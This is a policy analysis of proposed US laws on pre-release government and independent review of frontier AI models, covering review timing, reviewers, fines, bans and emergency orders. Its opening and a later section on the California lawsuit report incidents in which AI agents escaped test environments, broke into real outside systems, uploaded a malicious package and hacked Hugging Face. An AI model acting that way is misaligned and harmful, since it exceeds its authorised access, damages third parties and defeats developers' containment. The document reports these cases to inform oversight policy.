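Several models caused harm in 2026 while their developers were still testing them. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House finalized its voluntary tests of hacking ability in August, weeks after AI agents had breached companies. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given them internet access. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

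A requirement to submit a model a set time before release does not address tests run earlier. In their September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its cosigners cited such incidents when they asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

However, moving the trigger to internal use would help less than the letter suggests, because these models were being tested, and a statute might not count testing as internal use. Giving the weights to the NSA would not have disconnected the test computers from the internet either. An inspection of the test environment could have found the connection. A law could require such an inspection before any test in which a model can run programs or attack a network. The rule should apply to the reviewer too, since a government test of a hacking model can go wrong in the same way.

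The start of training is a good time for a developer to notify the reviewer, though it is too early to test the finished model. The March model's training took about 139 days, so notice on the first day would have given a reviewer more than four months to reserve chips and find specialists. The notice could be a single page giving the planned compute and the expected finishing date.

A law that requires submission before internal use must define use. Engineers run partly trained copies of a model throughout training to check its progress, so a law that counted each run as use would require submissions almost daily. The law could instead count only work other than evaluating the model, such as writing the company's software or helping to train the model's successor. Under that definition, internal use of the March model begins in April.

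Release is the easiest event for a regulator to prove because it happens in public. A check at release also covers safeguards that the company adds late, such as filters that block dangerous questions. A sound statute would therefore require the main test before internal use and a shorter one before release.

S. 5061 doesn't specify whether a corrected version of a model counts as a new model. If the company repairs a safety flaw on June 5, it might have to wait until June 26 to launch the repaired version, even though it could launch the flawed one on June 15. A statute should let the company make repairs during a review, provided it tells the reviewer what it changed, and should restart the waiting period only if the change makes the model substantially more capable.

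### Who should do the reviewing

The NSA is a strong candidate for testing hacking ability because it knows how foreign governments attack computers and can use classified information in its tests. But it also breaks into foreign systems, so if a submitted model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, the agency may prefer to exploit the flaw rather than help the software's developer fix it. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, which have supercomputers, scientists with security clearances and long experience of guarding secrets. Neither agency is the obvious place to test whether a model deceives its operators.

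The U.S. Senate bill S. 5616 proposed a review office in the Commerce Department and required eight other agencies, including the NSA and the Energy Department, to each lend it at least one employee for at least a year. A company would then deal with a single office. Roll Call reported that Cantwell's framework might instead divide the work between government specialists and third parties.

A Commerce Department reviewer would also need protection from political pressure. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the department's AI center, which the article calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) says that Warner and four other Democratic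 senators complained in August of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards for judging a model's national security risk. A statute could require the reviewer to publish its standards and record any contact with the White House about a particular model.

An IVO is more independent of the White House but less independent of the developer, which selects and pays it. The FRONTIER Act tries to offset this dependence on the developer through licensing. To get a license, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It can lose the license if models it verified fail to meet the standard, unless it identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make.

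The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over disasters involving models they assessed, except in cases of willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without some protection, few small organizations would agree to assess a model that might cause billions of dollars of damage. But with this immunity, an IVO's main reason to be careful is the risk of losing its license, and a regulator that has only two or three IVOs will hesitate to revoke a license. Letting the Under Secretary assign IVOs to developers would remove the temptation to please a client.

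Any reviewer needs enough staff. S. 5616 would have allowed its office to hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules, and authorized $50 million, which Congress would still have had to appropriate. If those 50 people each worked 240 days a year and the office received 60 models and major updates a year, it would have 200 days of staff time for each submission. Lengthening the review period from 21 to 45 days would not change this figure. A longer period would help when several models arrive together or when a single test takes a month to run, but an understaffed office would still fall behind.

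The FRONTIER Act partly allows for a shortage of IVOs. Very large developers must retain one within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement", or within 90 days of entering the tier if that is later. If the first such license came in January 2028, developers already in the tier would have until January 2029. However, a single license can trigger the deadline for all of them. If that IVO can take only one client and no other IVO is licensed, the remaining developers will break the law through no fault of their own. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on the number and capacity of IVOs, but the report would not extend anyone's deadline.

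### What a delay of three or six weeks costs

The length of the review period was in dispute even for the voluntary system. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of Trump's June order allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports that Trump withdrew that draft in May, partly because of the longer period. The White House settled on a maximum of 30 days.

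A 45-day review might not delay the launch of the March model. The company has about 11 weeks between the end of training and the launch, and it can run its own tests while the government runs others. It only needs to have a nearly final version ready by May 1.

The wait affects a company more if it would otherwise sell each model as soon as it was ready. If the company finishes a new version every 90 days, a 21-day wait takes up 23 percent of the time between versions, and a 45-day wait takes up half. The company still releases as many versions a year, because its engineers can work on the next one during the review, but its customers always get a model that is 21 or 45 days older than it could have been.

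Growth in training compute gives a rough idea of how much a review delay would help a rival that faces no review. If frontier training compute still grows fivefold a year, the rival can use 5^(21/365) ≈ 1.10 times as much compute after 21 days, and 5^(45/365) ≈ 1.22 times as much after 45. A 10 percent advantage is small in a field where developers measure progress in multiples, and 22 percent is still modest. Progress in training methods would add to both figures. A company that released minor updates every two weeks would be set back much more if each one needed a new 21-day review, so the rule on modifications probably matters more to developers than the choice between 21 and 45 days.

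### When the deadline passes without an answer

Under S. 5061, the company may launch on June 15 even if the NSA hasn't finished testing, provided the company gave access on time. King & Spalding note that the bill doesn't specify what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days. The NSA could presumably continue testing after the launch. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so the model would presumably stay off the market if the government made no decision.

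S. 5616 gave the office 90 days to review a model but did not require the company to wait for the result. The bill banned deployment only if the office had already prohibited it, and left any waiting period to later regulations. The company could have sent its notice on June 14 and launched the next day. The 90 days also began only when the office accepted the notice, so the office could have postponed its own deadline by taking longer to accept it.

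The government does not necessarily lose its power to act when it misses a deadline. In Brock v. Pierce County (1986), the Supreme Court allowed the Labor Department to recover misspent grant money after it had missed a 120-day limit, because Congress had not specified any consequence for missing it. Under S. 5616, a developer on day 91 of a review would not have known whether the government could still act. A review law should therefore state what happens if the government does not respond by the deadline.

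If a developer must wait for the reviewer's approval, however long it takes, officials can hold back a company they dislike without giving a reason that it could challenge in court. If developers may launch when the reviewer misses a deadline, an understaffed reviewer will let through models that nobody has tested, and developers may submit theirs just before a holiday. Drug law uses both rules. A company may not sell a new drug without express approval from the Food and Drug Administration, but it may generally begin testing the drug on people 30 days after applying, unless the agency objects. The looser rule for trials carries less risk because a trial involves relatively few people and the agency can stop it.

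The same distinction works for AI models. If the reviewer has not decided by the deadline, the company could be allowed to launch a model that stays on its own servers, but an open-weight release is irreversible and should require an express decision. In either case, the review period should start when the company has delivered everything on a published list, and the reviewer should be able to extend it once, by perhaps 21 days, if it gives written reasons. The statute should also provide that an expired deadline is not evidence of safety, so that a developer sued over harm the model caused cannot use an unfinished review as a defense.

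## Fines for refusing to submit a model

A company could fail to submit the March model in several ways, which do not all deserve the same penalty. It might refuse outright and launch on June 15 anyway, or hand over the weights ten days late. It might provide the weights but not the training records, or leave the worst scores out of its test results. It might also honestly believe that the demand is an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, or that the law does not cover its model because reinforcement learning should not count toward the threshold of 10^26 operations.

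The table shows the fines that three bills would impose. The FRONTIER Act column applies to very large developers, the only ones that must admit an IVO.

| What the company does | S. 2938 | S. 5061 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses outright | At least $1 million a day | Nothing before launch, then at least $100,000 a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Submits late | At least $1 million a day | Depends on when the NSA issues guidance | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
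| Withholds part of what it owes | At least $1 million a day | Same as refusing, if the bill required the missing part | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Gives false information | No specific rule | No specific rule | Up to $1 million a day in some reports, $10,000 a day in a registration |
| Honestly believes the law does not cover its model | No exception | No exception, but seven days to comply after a notice | No exception, but a judge may set a low fine |

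Of the three, the US Senate's S. 2938 distinguishes least between serious and minor violations. A developer that leaves out one file would owe at least $1 million a day, the same minimum as one that refuses everything, and a judge could not reduce the fine below that. The bill also sets no deadline for answering a request. If the Energy Department asked for the March model's 160 terabytes of training data on a Monday, it could claim that the violation began on Tuesday, although copying the data over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 36 hours.

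The US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act distinguishes more carefully between duties, but its list of punishable violations omits subsection (n), under which officials can demand the IVO's unredacted report. The list does include subsection (k), which a developer cannot violate because it only explains how state attorneys general sign up to receive reports. This looks like a lettering mistake. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order the company to hand over the report, because the power to seek an injunction covers the whole section.

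The FRONTIER Act's fine for failing to register is also low, at $10,000 a day for a large developer, or $3.65 million a year. A separate clause allows up to $1 million a day for any violation of the same section, but courts usually apply the more specific rule. The fine should be higher because few companies publish their AI spending, and registration is one of the few ways for the government to learn that a company has entered the large tier.

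### The days that S. 5061 counts

Under U.S. Senate bill S. 5061, a company that breaks the 21-day rule pays a fine for each day its model is on the market "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance" that the NSA issues after testing. The company can decide when to give the NSA access, but not when the guidance arrives.

Suppose the company launches on June 15 without submitting anything, then gives the NSA full access on July 1. If the NSA sends its guidance on August 30, the company owes at least $7.6 million for 76 days, 60 of which it spent waiting for the NSA. Read literally, the clause might let the fine grow indefinitely, because the guidance has to draw on "pre-deployment testing", which is impossible for a model that is already on sale. A court would probably accept later testing instead, but the company would need a lawsuit to confirm that.

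Under the clause, a company can also break the 21-day rule without being fined. If it gives access only five days before launch and the NSA still sends guidance before the launch, there are no days to count toward a fine.

Open-weight models create a worse problem, because the bill counts only days when the model is "controlled by that person". Once a developer posts the weights, it no longer controls the copies, so it could argue that the fine stopped on the release date. A better clause would count each day when a model is on the market and the NSA has not yet had 21 days of access. Under that clause, the fine in the July 1 example would stop on July 22. For open weights, the bill would also need a large fixed fine.

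S. 5061 is the only one of the three bills with a cure period for these fines, meaning time to correct a violation before the government acts. The Attorney General must notify the company and give it seven days to withdraw the model and provide access to the NSA. If the notice arrives on August 1 and the company does both on August 8, it will have sold an unsubmitted model for 54 days. The bill doesn't expressly cancel the fine for those days, but a right to cure would mean little if the company still owed it. The company's main punishment would then be having its model off the market, probably until August 29, when the NSA's 21 days would end.

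A cure period, which gives a company time to comply before fines begin, is fair to a company that misjudged whether the law covered its model. But it would also let a company that knew it was covered launch without review and comply only after the regulator sent a notice. Congress could limit the cure period to companies that told the regulator before launch why they thought the law did not apply to them. A company that had not done so would owe fines from the first day of its violation.

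### The cost of a 90-day refusal

If the company launches on June 15 and keeps refusing through September 12, it has sold the model for 90 days without a review. The fines are:

- S. 5061: 90 × $100,000 = $9 million or more
- S. 2938: 90 × $1 million = $90 million or more
- FRONTIER Act: up to 90 × $1 million = $90 million for a single continuing violation

The total fines depend on the start date and on what counts as one violation. S. 2938 does not require a launch, so if the Energy Department had asked for the weights on May 25 and the company had refused that day, the minimum would be $111 million. The FRONTIER Act does not define a violation, so if a company denied its IVO the weights, the test logs and interviews with staff, the government could argue that the company committed three violations a day, which would raise the maximum to $270 million.

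Fines of $9 million or $90 million are small for a leading developer. In a securities filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which is about $185 million a day. The smaller fine is about 0.05 percent of that quarter's revenue, and the larger is about 0.5 percent.

Fixed fines also soon become weaker deterrents in this industry because revenue grows so quickly. In the third quarter of 2025, $90 million would have been 6.4 percent of Anthropic's $1.4 billion revenue. Federal agencies adjust most civil penalties for inflation each year, but that adds a few percent, while Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold.

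Because the two Senate bills set only minimums, a court could impose much more than $9 million or $90 million, but neither bill gives criteria for choosing a higher figure. The FRONTIER Act gives none for choosing a lower one. Under the Clean Water Act, judges must consider the seriousness of the violation, the money the violator made from it, any history of violations, good-faith efforts to comply, and the effect of the penalty on the violator. A law on frontier AI model review could use the same list with almost no changes.

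### When refusing pays

A company that cares only about money will refuse if it expects to gain more than it loses. To deter it, a fine must satisfy:

p × F > G

Here F is the total fine, G is what the company gains by refusing, and p is the probability that the government finds out, sues and wins.

The March company would gain little by refusing, because it can submit its model while it finishes its own tests. A company that is ready to launch would gain more. Suppose it is the size of Anthropic, with revenue of $185 million a day, and a 21-day review would delay its launch by the full 21 days. The new model would add 10 percent to daily revenue, and half of that increase would remain after the cost of serving customers. Refusing would then gain the company 21 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $185 million ≈ $194 million.

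That gain is fixed, while the fine grows every day. The break-even point, the number of days after which refusing is no longer profitable, is the gain divided by the product of p and the daily fine.

| Daily fine | If the company is certain to pay | If the chance is one in two |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1,940 days | 3,880 days |
| $1 million | 194 days | 388 days |
| $9.25 million (5 percent of daily revenue) | 21 days | 42 days |

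At $100,000 a day, the company could refuse for more than five years before the fine exceeded the cost of the delay it avoided, even if it were certain to pay. If the chance of paying were one in two, the daily fine would have to exceed $4.3 million to deter a 90-day refusal.

If the company expects a review to keep its model off the market permanently, it gains about $9.25 million each day it refuses, far more than a fine of $1 million a day. If it has a 50% chance of having to pay, only a fine above $18.5 million a day would deter it. Fines as large as those in the bills might therefore persuade a company that wants to avoid a delay, but not one that is hiding a dangerous model.

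The probability p depends mostly on whether the refusal is public. Everyone can see a launch, so the main doubt is whether the government will sue and win. If a company uses a model only internally, the government may not know it exists.

Companies have reasons to comply besides fines, including their reputation and their government contracts. Developers already give CAISI access to models without facing any fine, and a small fine could make them less likely to do so. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, some of which began charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late. Late pickups at those centers roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the fine was dropped. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service. AI companies may not respond as parents did, but a developer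 could easily come to see $100,000 a day as the price of skipping a review.

Congress could instead tie the fine to the gain. Federal criminal law already lets courts fine an offender up to twice what it gained. At that maximum, a company with a one-in-two chance of paying would break even on average. But the government and the company would argue at length about how much the company had gained by launching three weeks early. A fine based on a percentage of revenue is cruder but much easier to calculate.

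### Fines in Europe and the states

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds for a fine include intentionally or negligently refusing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation. For a company with turnover of $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year, the maximum fine is about $2 billion, or 23 times the $90 million in the American example.

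The EU formula has a weakness too. It uses turnover from the preceding financial year, so it undercharges the fastest-growing companies. Four quarters of revenue at Anthropic's late-2025 pace would total $5.6 billion, and 3 percent of that is $168 million.

A one-time fine also gives a company little reason to comply after it has paid. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, therefore adds a daily penalty for platforms that deny the Commission access to data or algorithms. The penalty is up to 5 percent of average daily turnover and runs until the company complies. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, the maximum would be the $9.25 million a day in the table, or about $830 million over 90 days.

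American states have set much lower maximum fines. California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. From January 2027, New York will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires a company to submit a model, so the fines are for failing to publish or report. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* defends that approach, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

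There has been little enforcement so far in the states or in Europe, where the power to fine is only months old. In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. Fortune (2026) reported that penalties could reach millions of dollars and that the state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

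California's largest case against a frontier developer relies on laws older than SB 53, the state's first AI safety law. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. The state therefore brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of misleading the public and of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

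The case also shows why the definition of a violation matters. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. But California courts can count many more violations than that. In 2022, an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

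California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI disputes the premise of the suit. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesperson says the state appears to be singling out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The FRONTIER Act would still allow suits like this, because its preemption clause exempts generally applicable state laws that do not target AI developers.

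### Who sues

Under S. 5061, the director of NIST decides whether a company has launched a model in violation of the access rule and notifies the Attorney General, who must then enforce the rule. Because developers give access to the NSA rather than NIST, the NSA would first have to tell NIST that a developer had not provided access.

S. 2938 does not say who would collect its fine. A general federal statute lets the government sue for a civil fine when Congress has not specified another method. But the bill says only that a violator "shall be fined", a phrase Congress also uses for crimes, so a company could argue that the fine is criminal and that the government must prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. Writing "civil penalty" instead would settle the question.

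The FRONTIER Act also lets state attorneys general sue if they have opted in to receive reports. This protects against a Justice Department that does not want to act against a company the president favors. The protection is incomplete because a federal suit suspends any state suit over the same violations. The state suit can resume if the federal suit ends without a binding decision on the merits, but a federal settlement for a small penalty could prevent that if it counted as a binding decision.

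The Act also tries to stop states from starting a new suit while a federal one is under way. The version of this rule in the transparency section mistakenly cites the paragraph that authorizes state suits. The matching rule in the IVO section cites the right paragraph, so a court would probably correct the error.

Besides a fine, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction ordering the company to comply. This may be more powerful than the fine, because a judge can punish disobedience with fines that grow. In 2023, Twitter had to pay $350,000 because it obeyed a search warrant for Donald Trump's account three days late. A federal judge had set a fine of $50,000 for the first day, doubling every day, so the total would have passed $100 million on the eleventh day. The FRONTIER Act's largest fixed fine, up to $10 million a day, applies only to defying an emergency order.

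### What a jury must decide

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in most federal lawsuits over money. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court applied that guarantee to a penalty that the Securities and Exchange Commission had imposed for securities fraud in an in-house proceeding. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the kind of remedy mattered most. A civil penalty is a punishment, and historically only courts of law, which sat with juries, could punish in that way.

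The FRONTIER Act and S. 5061 leave it to the Attorney General or the states to collect fines, so a company could demand a jury and the fines would not conflict with Jarkesy. Under Tull v. United States (1987), the jury decides whether the company broke the law, and the judge can then set the amount of the fine. S. 2938 would conflict with Jarkesy only if the Energy Department tried to impose the fine itself, which the bill does not authorize.

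Congress might still want a regulator to act first, because an expert agency can move faster than a court. On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court approved one way of doing this in FCC v. AT&T. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered mobile carriers to pay fines for failing to protect customers' location data, including $57 million from AT&T and $47 million from Verizon. The process has four steps:

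- The FCC notifies the company of the alleged violation and lets it respond.
- The FCC issues an order setting the fine.
- If the company doesn't pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue.
- A jury hears the case from the beginning and owes the FCC's findings no deference.

The Court held that an order of this kind is not binding, so the FCC can issue it without a jury. At the trial, the Court wrote, "it is as if the Commission never found any facts at all" (quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, 2026). Justice Clarence Thomas was the only dissenter (U.S. Supreme Court, *No. 25-406*). He agreed with the majority about juries but would have given the carriers their money back because they had paid believing they had to.

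To copy this approach, a review law would have to meet the conditions that the Congressional Research Service draws from the ruling. The company must face no penalty or interest for not paying before the trial, and the agency may not hold the unpaid order against the company in other matters. An IVO regulator could therefore publish a finding that a developer had refused access, but could not use the unpaid fine as a reason to deny the developer another approval.

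The FCC's enforcement process is slow and depends on the Justice Department. News reports revealed the misuse of location data in 2018, the FCC issued its orders in 2024, and the legal challenge ended in the Supreme Court in 2026. A frontier AI model becomes obsolete in far less time. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could give an agency the power to bring its own lawsuits, which would at least remove the wait for another department.

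A jury could easily decide whether a company handed over its model's weights. Under S. 5061, however, the government must also prove that the model performs at a high level on dangerous tasks, which is harder when the company has refused the test that would measure this. Government experts could test the version on sale, or the court could order the company to provide access during the lawsuit. If the law used a compute threshold instead, the training logs would be enough to prove that the model is covered.

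### When a fine is excessive

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. In United States v. Bajakajian (1998), the Supreme Court held that a fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offense. Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The Court ruled that the government could not keep all of the money, partly because it came from a lawful source and partly because the failure to report it had deprived the government only of information.

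A developer that refused a review would make the same argument. Its case would be weak if it had knowingly withheld a model that could help people attack hospitals or power grids, because reviewing such a model could prevent serious harm. Courts also give weight to Congress's judgment of how serious an offense is. A $90 million fine would be small for a company that earns that much in half a day.

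Small companies would have a better claim, especially under S. 2938, which covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system. Suppose the medical software company that fine-tuned a large model has revenue of $5 million a year and takes 90 days to answer a request. It would owe at least $90 million, or 18 years of revenue, and the judge could not reduce the fine without holding that the minimum is unconstitutional in that case. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by setting a maximum, which lets the judge choose a fine suited to the case.

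The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects corporations. The Colorado Supreme Court held in 2019 that it does, in a case about a motel operator the state had fined $841,200 for going years without workers' compensation insurance. It also held that courts should judge each day's fine rather than the total. If federal courts agreed, a long refusal would not make a reasonable daily fine excessive.

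### Objections from industry

Business groups object to regulators that act as both prosecutor and judge. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in a series of briefs in the FCC litigation that a jury trial that might never happen does not satisfy the Seventh Amendment. The carriers added that no company wants to defy its main regulator just to get a trial. The Court rejected both arguments, and neither applies to bills that require the government to go to court first.

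A second complaint is that the FRONTIER Act has too many enforcers. In a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte, Rep. Scott Peters (D-Calif.) praised the bill for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards. Yet the bill lets any state attorney general who opts in sue over those standards, so courts in different states could interpret them differently. The rules on federal suits reduce that risk, but the bill has no rule for two states that sue over the same violation. Requiring those states to join a single case would address the complaint without making enforcement depend on the federal government.

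Not every AI company opposes regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California in August to add rules to SB 53. A company that already pays for safety testing has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for it too, but a fine they can ignore would not make them do so.

The strongest objection to daily fines is that they punish companies for asking a court whether the law covers them. A developer 1 percent over the compute threshold might have a reasonable case. If it litigated for a year under S. 2938 and lost, it would owe at least $365 million, so it might give in even if it was right. In Ex parte Young (1908), the Supreme Court struck down penalties so severe that they kept railroads from challenging a state law in court. In Sackett v. EPA (2012), it let an Idaho couple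 challenge an order about wetlands on their property before potential fines of up to $75,000 a day built up. A developer that received a formal demand for its model could probably sue immediately too.

Congress could explicitly allow a company that disputes whether the law covers its model to ask a court for a ruling within, perhaps, ten days of a demand to submit it. The fine would stop running while the company had a reasonable argument and kept the model off the market. If the company launched the model before the ruling and lost, it would owe the fine for every day since the demand.

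## Release bans, emergency orders and criminal penalties

A company can pay a fine and keep selling its model. A ban removes that option, so it can work even on a company that would gain more from its model than any fine would cost. A ban also does more damage than a fine if the government is wrong about the model.

### Bans that take effect without a decision

The simplest ban, in S. 2938, prohibits deploying a covered model without meeting the Energy Department's requests. If the March company refuses to hand over the weights, its launch on June 15 is illegal from the first sale. The department does not have to find the model dangerous, which is a great advantage when nobody outside the company has examined it.

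The ban is weaker than it sounds because the bill's only penalty is the daily fine. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop the sales. In Wyandotte Transportation Co. v. United States (1967), the Supreme Court let the government seek remedies that a law on navigable waters did not mention, but a court might not extend that reasoning to S. 2938. A sentence authorizing injunctions would remove that doubt. The ban also covers only deployment, so a company could refuse review and keep using the model internally while the fine grew.

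The US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act has a broader ban, but its condition is much easier to meet. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it pays a fee and keeps a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The Under Secretary has no express power to reject or cancel a complete statement, so a company that denies its IVO access can stay registered.

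A company could also break the rule through no fault of its own. A developer must renew its statement by the date of any material change, and a privately held one must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. If an investor passes 5 percent on a Tuesday and the developer finds out on Friday, the developer will have been running its model illegally for three days. A judge would be very unlikely to order a shutdown over that, but a 30-day grace period would remove the problem.

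Congress could make the registration requirement a real sanction by also requiring a certificate from the IVO that it has received the access it requested. A very large developer without the certificate could not renew its registration and would have to stop. Because an IVO is a private company with its own interests, the Under Secretary should settle any dispute about whether its requests were reasonable.

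### How an emergency order works

The FRONTIER Act's main power to stop a model belongs to the commerce secretary. The secretary may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers developers in all three tiers. Suppose the secretary acts against the March model five days before its launch:

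- **June 10:** The secretary serves a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The company must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
- **June 12:** The company applies for a hearing. It had until June 20 to do so.
- **July 12:** The secretary's decision is due. At the hearing, the secretary must show the company all the information behind the order and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it.
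- **July 15:** The secretary issues a final order with a written finding. If the secretary decided on July 12 and issued no final order, the provisional order would lapse on July 19.
- **October 13:** The final order lapses after 90 days, unless the secretary makes a new finding on current facts and renews it for up to 90 more. The bill does not limit the number of renewals.

A provisional order can last at most 45 days, in this case until July 25. If the secretary has not decided by then, no final order can follow, and the secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. S. 5616, by contrast, attached no clear consequence to a missed deadline.

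An order can be narrow, such as one that blocks anonymous accounts but lets hospitals keep their access, or one that forbids the company to connect the model to the internet. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it. The company can apply to have it lifted at any time, and the secretary has 14 days to answer.

The order also covers fine-tuned and merged versions of the model, as well as later models trained "in substantial part" on its outputs. That includes distilled models, which the bill's compute threshold largely misses. But the secretary cannot use the power against a model that starts out small, however dangerous it is. The hacking model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations, for example, would be exempt because it is not a frontier model.

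The word "imminent" restricts the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now, even if the disaster is years away. Federal law on surface coal mining defines imminent danger more tightly, as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone can correct it.

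The company can challenge the order in court once it is final, but only in the federal district court in Washington. The judge must set a schedule within ten days, and the order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge may overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this test, the judge checks whether the secretary's reasoning is coherent and can uphold the order without agreeing with its conclusion. The losing side has 30 days to appeal.

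The bill applies the same test to a stay, a temporary suspension of the order. Judges normally grant a stay when a company will probably win and would suffer serious harm while it waits. Under the bill, the judge apparently has to decide first that the order is unlawful, and a 90-day order may expire before then.

### Is refusing review enough to justify an order?

If the company locks out its IVO and announces that it will launch anyway, the secretary must still find a catastrophic risk. The refusal does not establish what the model can do, since the company might be hiding terrible test results or protecting a valuable training method. It also deprives the secretary of the report that would normally support the finding.

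The secretary may have other evidence, such as incident reports, statements from employees, an earlier version's test scores or tests of the released product. The refusal could then be decisive. In Baxter v. Palmigiano (1976), the Supreme Court let prison officials count an inmate's silence against him in a disciplinary hearing, but stressed that under the state's rules silence alone was not enough to find him guilty. The FRONTIER Act does not define "adequate evidence", but in federal contracting rules the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. A refusal would probably meet it if the company's earlier model was worrying, but probably not if its earlier models were harmless.

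If the secretary has enough evidence to issue an order, the secretary can also use it to force the review, by suspending the model and making a completed IVO assessment one of the criteria for lifting the suspension.

The U.S. Senate bill S. 5616 treated refusal even less sensibly. Its office could prohibit a model only after a review, and an initial review could begin only after the developer sent a notice. A developer could therefore avoid both the prohibition and the prison term for deploying a prohibited model by sending nothing. It would still have faced a fine of up to $1 million a day and any relief the Attorney General could get from a court.

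Drug law handles this better by making the refusal itself the violation. Since 2012, federal law has treated a drug as adulterated, and so illegal to sell, if the owner of the factory that made it delays, limits or refuses an inspection. The government does not have to prove that the drug is harmful. A model review law could copy this with an access order. If a company still refused access ten days after a formal demand, the regulator could suspend the model's deployment and internal use until the company complied. The regulator would need to establish only whether the company had given the access it owed. Without such a rule, the less the government knows about a developer, the harder it is to use the FRONTIER Act's strongest power against that developer.

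### The penalties for defying an order

A company that violates an emergency order owes up to $10 million per violation per day. In the earlier example, a company the size of Anthropic gained about $9.25 million a day by keeping a new model on the market, so this fine would barely exceed the gain even if the company were certain to pay.

The injunction matters more. To get one, the Attorney General need only show that the developer has violated the order or is about to, while most plaintiffs must also prove that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The injunction also binds anyone who knows about it and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer. That might include a cloud company that keeps renting chips to the developer after receiving a copy of the injunction. Few developers could run a large model for long without rented chips.

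Anyone who willfully violates an order, or willfully directs or induces a violation, faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This gives executives a personal reason to obey. In Bryan v. United States (1998), the Supreme Court explained that a person normally acts willfully only if they know their conduct is unlawful. A chief executive who read the order and told staff to keep the model running would therefore be guilty, but an engineer who had never heard of it would not. An executive who relied in good faith on legal advice that the order did not cover a retrained version would have a reasonable defense.

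Refusing an IVO is not a crime under the bill. Reserving prison for people who defy an order is sensible, because an order names the model and describes what has to stop. A defendant would have little basis for arguing that the law was too vague to follow, whereas one might make that argument under the superintelligence bill.

However, the criminal penalty may be unconstitutional for provisional orders. Violating one is a crime from the first day, but ordinary judicial review is unavailable until the secretary issues a final order. In United States v. Mendoza-Lopez (1987), the Supreme Court held that if an administrative decision plays a critical role in a criminal conviction, the defendant must have had some meaningful review of it. Congress could limit the prison term to violations of final orders or let a court review provisional ones.

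### The only federal route

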